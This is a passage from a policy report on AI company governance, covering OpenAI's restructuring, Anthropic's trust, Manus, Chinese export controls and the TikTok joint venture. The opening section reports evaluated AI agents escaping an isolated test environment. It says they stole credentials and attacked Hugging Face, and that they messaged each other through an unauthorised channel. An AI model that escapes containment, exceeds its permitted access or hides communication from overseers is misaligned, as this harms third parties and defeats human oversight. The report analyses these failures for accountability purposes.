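The hardest test of the new structure came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They stole credentials, ran code on the platform's servers and copied private code. About a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI learned that its models were responsible.

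There had been warnings. Not For Private Gain reports that agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. On 27 June OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. It has acknowledged that it was not running its monitors of models' reasoning on these evaluations.

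Each of these decisions concerned safety, so the corporation's directors and the committee had authority over them. But the attack happened during testing, when OpenAI had no release for the committee to halt. The committee's remit does include development, and its approval right might have covered the decision to resume the tests. But the committee is part-time and could have intervened only if it knew about the tests, and OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told it about the earlier incidents.

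The restructuring is hard to blame for these failures. The same committee, under the same chair, oversaw safety before October 2025, and the failures were in monitoring and in the judgement of the staff who ran the tests. The loss of safety staff, which critics also cite, began before the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, the first two of which, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, were gone by the end of 2024. Anyone who thinks the old structure would have done better has to explain what its board would have noticed that the new one missed.

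Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had made two formal requests to delay a model, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Kolter's account partly answers that criticism, since delaying releases imposes a constraint on the business, but it doesn't settle whether the committee would have refused a release that the company badly wanted.

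OpenAI also defends the new structure on financial grounds. It gave the nonprofit a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, and OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain supports the funding but argues that the nonprofit's right to extra shares creates a conflict of interest. The nonprofit receives those shares only if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so it would gain from rapid growth even though it is supposed to slow a dangerous release.

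### California's lawsuit

In October 2025 Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan". In November 2026 his office was suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It accuses them of using a flawed environment to test models they knew were dangerous, and of misleading customers and the public about their safeguards.

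Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and then obstructed the investigation, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

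The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Both apply to companies that have never signed a memorandum, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against Alder. The memorandum may still have helped, because it gave his office regular meetings with OpenAI's managers and kept the nonprofit responsible for safety, which makes the Foundation a natural defendant alongside the corporation.

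The court hearing the lawsuit may also decide whether an AI company's published safety assurances count as statements that can deceive customers, which the privacy cases left open. If they do, a buyer that left a seller's framework on its website and ignored it would face a similar claim in California. If the judge finds these assurances too general to mislead anyone, voluntary frameworks will be even harder to enforce, whether or not the company changes owner.

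The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, both defendants together would owe at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements to individual customers could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking binding orders to change its practices. Those orders would probably matter most for safety, and a judge could extend them to OpenAI's successors, which the memorandum doesn't cover.

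OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, which supports his point about the industry. However, Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's incident was the most serious.

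Delaware's Department of Justice is also investigating OpenAI, and subpoenaed the company a year after approving its restructuring, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Neither state has won a ruling yet, but both officials who negotiated the terms are still using their powers, which the critics could not be sure would happen in 2025.

### Anthropic's trust and its listing

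Anthropic went public in November 2026 without an attorney general negotiating its safety governance. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created to help it put its public mission ahead of short-term profit. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

The listing changed who owns Anthropic's shares, but it didn't move the models or the staff. Fortune reported in October 2026, after the company filed to go public, that the trust keeps its power to elect most of the directors. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders can give away their other shares without losing that majority, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control, which protects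 Anthropic's commitments from investors who might want faster releases but leaves those commitments dependent on the trustees and the founders.

The founders' majority ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a precaution because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong.

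If a supermajority rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards it, the founders could block any amendment but would need other shareholders' votes to pass one. If that share lapsed, the founders could no longer block amendments, and large investors could find it easier to change the trust. The trust would then be least protected from shareholders after the founders had left, when it would be the main remaining check on the board.

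The trust is also harder for outsiders to enforce than OpenAI's terms. According to lawyers who helped design it, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but members of the public can't. Anthropic also has no nonprofit parent that would give an attorney general the power Jennings and Bonta had over OpenAI. If the trustees stopped using their votes to protect the mission, most of those who could enforce the agreement would stand to profit from not doing so.

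## What changes when researchers or headquarters move to another country

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all changed their structure or ownership without leaving the United States. A move abroad involves a second government. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing is an example of researchers moving within one company. Manus, a start-up that began in Beijing, moved its legal home to Singapore, but China still claimed authority over it.

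### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft opened Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998, and it became the company's largest research institute outside the United States. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was seeking visas to move some of its leading AI researchers to Vancouver. The plan could have affected 20 to 40 people, according to Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada* (2023). The laboratory denied a broader rumour that it would leave China altogether, which does not rule out moving some researchers.

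According to a summary of the report by TechNode, a technology news site, Microsoft said the Vancouver laboratory would take staff from its sites around the world and be "organizationally aligned" with the Beijing office, so researchers who moved would stay within the same organisation. Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments a year later as a single company, so a transfer between these two offices doesn't change which company is responsible for meeting them.

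Location affected what Microsoft's researchers could work on. By January 2024, the company's leaders had been debating the future of its Beijing laboratory for at least a year, and American officials had questioned whether Microsoft could keep about 200 advanced researchers there. Fudzilla's *Microsoft clings to China lab despite US pressure* (2024), which retells a New York Times report, describes "guardrails" that kept the laboratory out of politically sensitive work. According to the original report, Microsoft restricted the laboratory's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, and refused to hire from Chinese universities with military ties. It also kept researchers in China off the small teams with early access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, while researchers in Vancouver could use OpenAI's systems freely.

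Access to advanced models therefore differed by site, at least at that time. A researcher who moved from Beijing to Vancouver could gain access to OpenAI's systems without changing employer or nationality. The American directive on two of Anthropic's models instead singled out foreign nationals. A rule based on location is easier for a company to apply, since it knows where its offices are, but the company can change who has access by moving people. Moving 40 researchers to Vancouver would have provided access that Microsoft had previously withheld to up to a fifth of the Beijing laboratory.

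Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, covers the company's most capable models and sorts them by what they can do, with no exemption for a particular laboratory or country. If researchers in Beijing trained a sufficiently capable model, Microsoft would have to assess it for the same risks as a model trained at its American headquarters. But most of a research laboratory's output falls well short of the frontier, so the access controls affect its daily work more than the framework does.

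The laboratory has since expanded, and Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* page lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. The Singapore site opened in 2025, and Microsoft Research's *One year in* (2026) describes its work with government, universities and industry there. Microsoft doesn't explain on the *About us* page whether the sites have different access to models, and it may have changed the Beijing restrictions since 2024.

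Microsoft's other reductions in China mostly affected its commercial units. In May 2024 it offered 700 to 800 staff in China the chance to move to countries including the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Wall Street Journal. They worked in cloud computing and AI operations, and the reports didn't identify any of them as members of the research laboratory. In June 2026 the company laid off an estimated 200 to 400 people at Azure, its cloud business, and offered some of them transfers to Canada. Feng (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*, reported that several other engineering teams in China, including the Microsoft AI teams, kept their jobs.

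The cuts are part of a longer retreat in which Microsoft shut at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in China over five years, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters report from August. The company considered leaving in 2023, when some executives thought the country brought too much political risk for too little revenue. Microsoft said in 2024 that China accounted for 1.5 per cent of its global revenue. It stayed partly because it earned money from Chinese companies with overseas operations, such as ByteDance, and partly to keep access to Chinese engineers.

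Closing the Beijing laboratory would have removed the risk that someone there misused Microsoft's models or passed them on. But researchers who didn't want to emigrate could have joined Chinese AI companies, where Microsoft's framework and access controls wouldn't apply to them. One of Microsoft's Beijing teams later did this, even though the company hadn't closed its office.

### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024 a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models built by further training other developers' open models. The largest was based on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI. The team posted the weights of two of the models for anyone to download, then withdrew them within about a day. It said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step in Microsoft's release process that checks how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. The team promised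 to finish the test quickly and release the models again.

The withdrawal had little effect on who could use the models. People who had already downloaded the weights uploaded copies elsewhere, and commercial services began offering the largest model. Its licence allowed this, and Microsoft couldn't revoke the permission it had given. A year later, Microsoft had still not restored the official version, but the copies were still available.

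The team worked mainly in Beijing, apparently for Microsoft's software engineering centre there and not for Microsoft Research Asia. It said it made the mistake because it hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process. A team at headquarters could have done the same, so the distance may not have been the cause. The episode does show that a company-wide rule works only if local staff know about it, and that Microsoft had no technical barrier to block the upload until someone confirmed that the test had been done.

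In May 2025 the WizardLM team's leader, Can Xu, announced that the team had left Microsoft for Hunyuan, the AI model group of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Unlike Inflection's staff, who joined Microsoft as part of a deal between the two companies, the WizardLM researchers simply changed jobs. Tencent hasn't signed the Seoul commitments, though it joined a similar pledge that a Chinese industry alliance organised in December 2024. The researchers took their knowledge from a company that had published a frontier safety framework to one that hadn't, without a merger, a sale or a change of country.

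### Manus moves to Singapore and joins Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding and market research with little supervision. Its makers founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022 and registered a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., around 2023. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for Chambers, a legal publisher, traces these steps from company records and press reports. Engineers at the Beijing company developed the early version of Manus, and founder Xiao Hong still held 28 per cent of that company in early 2025.

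Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm. In July it closed its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the move let the company avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue above $100 million.

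On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the undisclosed price at $2 billion or more. According to Fortune (2025), Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. These promises seemed to complete a move meant to satisfy American concerns about China.

Within days, on 8 January, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March officials called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing. Reuters reported that the authorities had since barred both from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the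 restriction as advice rather than a formal ban, and the ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

On 27 April China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced a ban on Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. They had a preliminary deadline of several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block*. Meta maintained that the purchase had complied with the law. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back.

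Separating the data took longer. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), dated 11 August, announced that the company would delete data that certain users had generated since the day Meta bought it. Those users could save a copy beforehand and restore it two days later, so their data stayed with Manus only if they saved it. On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again under its founders.

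Manus's separation from Meta also undid the promise about Chinese ownership. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) lists three early investors, HSG (also known as HongShan), ZhenFund and Tencent, among the participants in the planned buyback. In October Manus's parent raised more than $500 million in a round that was led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and included all three. It has also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing in 2027 at the earliest, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The joint venture would move Manus's legal home, which had shifted from Beijing to Singapore, at least partly back to China.

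### The legal basis for China's order

An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so China needed a reason to treat the purchase as an investment in China. The only legal basis it has confirmed using is its security review of foreign investment, which resembles the American government's review of foreign takeovers. *The Manus Decision* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

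The review rules cover direct and indirect investment in China. They require the parties to notify the government before a foreign investor takes control of a business in a sensitive field, which can include key technologies and important internet services. Control means owning more than half the shares, or having enough influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. If reviewers find a threat to national security after the deal has closed, they can order the investor to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal, and the parties can't appeal.

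Applying this to Manus takes one more step, which the regulator hasn't explained. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the target as the "Manus acquisition project". O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that the one-sentence order targets a project rather than a legal entity. The Chambers article suggests that officials saw the product, technology and team as one continuing business that began in China and kept the same character when a Singaporean company took it over. On that reading, Meta's purchase counted as an indirect investment in that business.

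Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, reaches much the same conclusion in *The Meta-Manus deal*. Zhou describes the principle as substance over form, and thinks officials were worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival. Both explanations are plausible, but the order gave no reasons, so both are inferences. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Beijing company's early work was enough on its own to prompt the order, or whether the founders' continuing ties to China were also needed.

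The other laws that the commerce ministry mentioned may not have applied. China's export catalogue lists some AI technology, but for speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces it covers only tools designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. The Chambers article finds no public evidence that Manus's technology fits that description. Zhou considers export control a serious concern in the case only if the technology is in a controlled category.

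China could enforce the order because much of what Manus needed was still within the government's reach. The founders were in Beijing, and one of them had held a large stake in the original Chinese company. If the founders and all the assets had been permanently abroad, officials could have issued the same order, but compliance would have been less likely. New Chinese rules on outbound investment extend the government's claim by basing it on where a technology originated rather than where its owner is registered, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. The article also attributes this reasoning to the regulator in the Manus case, which goes further than the published order.

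Manus is a striking example for the drafting view, even though it concerns national security. China kept its authority over the company after it changed its legal home, headquarters and owner, because officials interpreted the law as covering a business with Chinese origins. A safety duty that followed a model's origin in the same way would be very hard for a developer to escape by moving. But a developer couldn't easily tell how many years of work, staff or lines of code would have to come from elsewhere before the original country lost its claim.

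### Whether safety policy featured at all

None of the order, the ministry's list of laws to examine or Manus's two notices to its users mentions a safety framework. The governments and companies were concerned with ownership, technology, data and staff. This is partly because Manus builds its agent on other developers' models instead of training its own foundation model, so the American frontier laws wouldn't cover it. Manus also hadn't signed the Seoul commitments. Meta had signed them and published a safety framework, but neither gave it any grounds to resist the order.

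Leaving China affected one safety-related duty. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must often pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who check the political content of a model's answers as well as other risks. The Chinese version of Monica, an earlier product from the same company, completed this registration in March 2025. The duty no longer applies once a company stops offering such services in China. Singapore relied mainly on voluntary guidance for AI at the time, so no regulator had to assess the agent again before it continued operating from there. Critics of Chinese censorship may nevertheless welcome the move from a binding system to a largely voluntary one.

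Manus's main safeguards probably come from its suppliers. At the launch, Ji said the agent used Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer that supplies a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it and cut off those who break its rules. Anthropic's ban on organisations under Chinese control could therefore matter more to Manus than any policy of its own. Manus's investors haven't published their stakes, so an outsider can't tell whether the ban covers Manus. A joint venture incorporated in China would find it harder to keep access to Claude. If Manus had to replace Claude with another model, its users would get whatever safeguards the new supplier had built, even if the product kept its name and looked the same.

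### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, six months after the Manus order, China's commerce and science ministries proposed rules that would give officials a more specific basis for intervening in some future cases. The draft adds 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that 14 of the new entries are prohibitions, including the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

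For companies that move, the most important distinction is between sending a model abroad and letting people abroad use it. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers send requests to a model on someone else's servers. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. The table shows how the draft would probably treat the options of Alder, the imaginary developer, if it had started in Beijing.

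| What Alder does | Probable treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign customers through an API from China | Outside the new controls on models |
| Runs its model on servers in Singapore | Needs a licence if the model contains restricted technology |
| Exports the core technology of a model trained on sensitive national data | Prohibited |
| Shares technology that it has already published openly | Exempt |

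If Alder moved its registration to Singapore and left the weights in Beijing, it could keep its foreign customers without an export licence for the model. But its safety staff might also end up in Singapore, away from the servers they were supposed to secure. Moving the engineers could also count as exporting technology, because Chinese law includes technical services in that category.

The distinction would also affect testing. A foreign government institute could run many evaluations of Alder's model through the API. Some tests need more access, such as those that check whether a little extra training removes a model's safeguards, and Alder might have to send the weights abroad for them. A developer that had agreed to such a test would then need a licence to carry out the agreement.

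The commerce ministry says one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse, but their main effect would be to let officials decide which technology leaves the country. A licence doesn't depend on the buyer adopting the seller's safety framework, though officials could in principle add that condition, since they will already be reviewing these transfers. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any country. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States were meanwhile making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. So far, those talks and the export rules have dealt with AI risks separately.

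The draft isn't final, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the ministries published it, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A start-up that wanted to repeat Manus's move to Singapore might therefore have to inform the government before leaving.

### Nexperia

Microsoft's restrictions in Beijing depend on local managers following instructions from headquarters. In 2025, the chipmaker Nexperia faced conflicting orders from two governments. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and electronics, so its case doesn't involve AI models. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, which has its headquarters in the Netherlands and a large factory in Dongguan, China.

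On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block major decisions at Nexperia, because it feared that the company's technology and production would move to China. At the request of several Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, where workers finished most of the company's chips.

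In October the Chinese unit told its staff to follow its own management. They could refuse outside instructions, including those from the Dutch head office, unless the unit's legal representative in China had approved them. Headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, saying the unit hadn't met its payment terms. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. In November China began allowing exports again and the Dutch minister suspended the order, but the two halves of the company were still in dispute.

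Nexperia owned its Chinese unit throughout, and its internal rules presumably had not changed. But the unit had its own factory, staff and local managers, and it was subject to a government that supported its resistance. As owner, headquarters had the right to instruct the unit but no practical way to make it obey.

An AI company in the same position would have less leverage in one respect, because a local unit that already had a model's weights could run them for as long as it had computing power, whereas Dongguan needed new wafers to keep making chips. Headquarters could withhold newer versions or shut off computing that it controlled, but it couldn't take back the copy. An access control that keeps the weights off local servers would survive such a dispute better than a safety framework that local managers would have to choose to follow. Microsoft used a control of that kind when it excluded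 its Beijing researchers from early work with GPT-4, while WizardLM-2's toxicity test depended on the team remembering to run it.

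## How obligations were written into the TikTok joint venture

Unlike Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese halves, which fell out without an agreed plan for separating them, TikTok's American business had a plan. Congress set out what a separation had to achieve, the president ruled that a proposed deal met those requirements, and a new company took on specific duties that another firm would check. This is the fullest example of obligations designed to survive a split, but they concern users' data, video recommendations and content, not the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks address. The case can therefore show how such terms work in practice, but not whether they would make a powerful model safer.

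### What the 2024 law required

About 170 million Americans use TikTok, a short-video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. Members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could use it to collect Americans' data or to influence what they watched. In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The text of the act appears in the notes to Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*.

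The act prohibits app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating apps that ByteDance operates, but it doesn't order ByteDance to sell anything. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each American user, or up to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million users. It applies to companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle, which American courts can easily reach.

The ban lifts if ByteDance carries out a "qualified divestiture". The president decides, after a review by several agencies, whether a deal meets two conditions:

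- **Control.** A foreign adversary, a category that includes China, must no longer control the app. Control includes a stake of 20 per cent or more, held directly or indirectly by people or companies based in such a country.
- **Operational relationship.** The deal must rule out any operational relationship between the app's American business and its former affiliates under foreign adversary control. This includes "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement to share data.

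The act also covers successors to ByteDance or TikTok that a foreign adversary controls, so ByteDance couldn't avoid the ban by moving the app into a new Chinese-controlled company. The Seoul commitments have no clause covering successors.

The condition on operational relationships addressed the risk that a separate company with new shareholders would still depend on ByteDance's engineers and software. ByteDance had already offered safeguards without a sale in its 2023 proposal, Project Texas. It would have stored American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code, with Oracle as a partner. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that the eventual deal closely resembles that proposal, apart from the ownership.

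### How the president judged the deal

The ban took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld the act. The act allows a single extension of up to 90 days, but President Trump suspended enforcement five times. The last came on 25 September in *Executive Order 14352* (Trump, 2025), which determined that a proposed framework agreement would be a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the contracts to carry it out.

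On control, Trump relied on ByteDance and its affiliates owning less than 20 per cent of a new American joint venture. On the operational relationship, he gave three reasons: the venture would operate the algorithms and code and make decisions on content; an American company would run the cloud that stored sensitive user data; and "trusted security partners" would monitor software updates, algorithms and data flows. The order doesn't mention a licence or explain how the venture could use an algorithm belonging to ByteDance without cooperating with it.

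The order makes the attorney general the government's representative under the framework agreement, with a right to receive information from the venture and its security partners. It also calls for an agreement between some of the investors and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers. That agreement must align the investors' economic incentives with compliance, but the order doesn't explain how. The idea is promising for AI companies too, because shareholders may otherwise see safety spending only as a cost. The law firm Thompson Hine noted at the time that the framework agreement wasn't public.

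### The company that took over

The TikTok USDS Joint Venture announced its creation on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15 per cent, and ByteDance holds 19.9 per cent. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own 30.1 per cent, according to the trade publication TechInformed. Other new investors, including Michael Dell's family office, hold the remaining 5 per cent.

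ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, and together with affiliates of its existing investors it owns half the venture. Its own stake of 19.9 per cent is just under the legal limit of 20 per cent. The act counts the combined stakes of owners based in foreign adversary countries, so if another Chinese owner acquired 0.1 per cent, the total would reach the limit.

The board has seven members, most of them American. Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business, sits alongside executives from Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX and the trading firm Susquehanna, and an adviser to the investment firm TPG. The seventh member, Raul Fernandez of the technology company DXC, chairs the venture's security committee and is the only director the venture describes as independent. TechInformed reports that, under the terms in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), ByteDance chooses one director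 and has no seat on that committee.

TikTok's existing American entities, which ByteDance still owns, kept e-commerce, advertising and marketing. They also manage "global product interoperability", which lets Americans see videos from abroad and reach viewers there. Gordon suggests the venture's limited role may explain its low valuation of about $14 billion. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* cites analysts' estimates that TikTok's American advertising alone brings in about that much each year.

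The venture grew out of a unit TikTok had set up to protect American data. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its security chief, Will Farrell, both came from that unit. Supporters of the continuity view would expect this to help, because the staff already knew the systems. Critics who distrusted TikTok's earlier safeguards could see it as a concern.

### Five obligations

The venture is responsible for four of the five main obligations, and Oracle for the fifth. The table shows who checks each one and how much detail the venture gave about it when the deal closed.

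| Obligation | Who owes it | Who checks it | Detail in the closing announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep American users' data in Oracle's US cloud | The venture | Outside cybersecurity auditors and Oracle | Names of the security standards |
| Retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data | The venture | Oracle | A brief description |
| Review the apps' source code | The venture, with Oracle's help | Oracle | A brief description |
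| Set content policy and moderate content | The venture | No outside checker named | A general promise of transparency reports |
| Audit compliance with the national security terms | Oracle | The attorney general can receive its findings | Oracle's title of "Trusted Security Partner", but not the terms |

The **data storage** obligation is the most precise of the five. The venture has promised to follow published standards, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Outsiders can therefore at least look up what an auditor should check. In March 2026 the venture's general counsel told the White House that ByteDance's staff and systems could not directly access or retrieve data from the secured environment.

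A former ByteDance employee alleges that data reaches the company anyway. The anonymous employee makes the claim in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026), a court filing made with two shareholders in TikTok's competitors. The filing describes the venture's data scientists as largely new and inexperienced. It alleges that they write database queries with ByteDance staff, some of them in China, and often send back the results, giving ByteDance aggregated data about American users. Both accounts could be true, because a ban on direct access doesn't stop authorised staff from sending out results. Whether doing so breaks the venture's obligations depends on how the unpublished terms define data sharing.

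**Retraining** changes what the algorithm has learned. A recommendation algorithm predicts which videos will hold a viewer's attention, based on how people responded to earlier ones. Training it on American data could weaken a bias that somebody introduced through the old data. It wouldn't necessarily change ByteDance's code or the goals ByteDance set, such as how much to value watching time over comments. The announcement doesn't specify whether the venture trains the algorithm from scratch or starts from ByteDance's version. Starting from ByteDance's version could retain more of the original behaviour.

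**Source-code review** matters most if ByteDance still writes the code. In 2024 TikTok told a federal court that a new team of engineers would need years to learn enough to maintain the platform. Tan, Reid and Doe allege that the venture has too few engineers and relies on ByteDance's. If they are right, reviewers must look for hidden functions in a large, changing body of code written by ByteDance's staff. The problem would be harder for AI developers, because nobody can read a model's weights line by line like source code.

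Content policy is the clearest transfer of power, since the venture has authority over moderation decisions. But Americans soon worried about the new owners' influence, and in the days after the deal closed, users accused TikTok of suppressing videos critical of Trump. The venture blamed a power cut at a data centre and a "cascading systems failure". Gordon reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed instances of suppression, and that he ordered the state's justice department to investigate. A technical fault and deliberate suppression can look the same to users, so the venture's authority over content policy needs an independent check at least as much as its data storage does.

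The arrangement relies on Oracle's audits. TikTok's internal memo, reported in Axios' *Scoop*, makes Oracle responsible for "auditing and validating compliance" with the national security terms. Oracle also hosts the data, helps to review the code, owns 15 per cent of the venture and has an executive on its board. It would therefore be auditing some of its own work, and bad findings could reduce the value of its investment. However, Oracle has closer access to the systems than most outside auditors would get, and it would risk its reputation with government customers if it hid a breach. An AI company that copied this model could keep the technical access but choose an auditor with no shares in the business.

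### The algorithm licence

The closing announcement doesn't mention a licence. *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, found it unclear from the announcement who owned the algorithm. But Trivium China reports that Chew told staff in December that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. Bloomberg reported that the fee could reach half of the American profits, according to Gordon.

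A licence also helped ByteDance deal with Chinese law. American law pushed ByteDance to give up the algorithm, but China has restricted exports of recommendation technology since 2020, so ByteDance would have needed Beijing's approval to sell it outright. When the joint venture deal closed, Trump publicly thanked President Xi for approving it. Three months later, however, China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus.

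Critics, including Senator Markey, say the licence is the kind of cooperation that Congress prohibited. Before the deal closed, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that the law's "guardrails" should limit ByteDance's role in the algorithm. Tan, Reid and Doe also say that ByteDance's role in e-commerce and advertising and Chew's seat on the board are forbidden operational relationships. They allege that the two companies share legal and personnel staff, internal software and AI models.

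The filing adds that Apple's and Google's app stores still list a ByteDance subsidiary as TikTok's publisher. In Apple's store, the American app has the same identification number as TikTok in Russia and Pakistan. Anyone can check these listings, but they don't show who runs the servers or the recommendations. No court has tested the claims about shared staff. They come mainly from the former employee, who lost his job and holds ByteDance stock units that he thinks the deal devalued.

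Defenders of the deal distinguish between owning an algorithm and operating it. Trump's order places the algorithm's operation under the venture's control. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, made a related argument that the current code was no longer ByteDance's because the venture was revising the app's most important software. However, the opinion interprets a different statute and doesn't discuss the licence.

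This defence works well if ByteDance hands over a copy and then leaves the venture alone, since a company can run licensed software for years without dealing with its owner. It is much weaker if ByteDance keeps supplying updates or engineers, which is cooperation in the ordinary sense. A fee based on profits would also give ByteDance a continuing stake in the algorithm's performance. If ByteDance could end the licence, the venture might lose the technology behind its main product. Alder's spun-off successor could likewise lose its model if it only licensed it, and its former parent could use that threat to influence its safety decisions.

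### Who can enforce the terms

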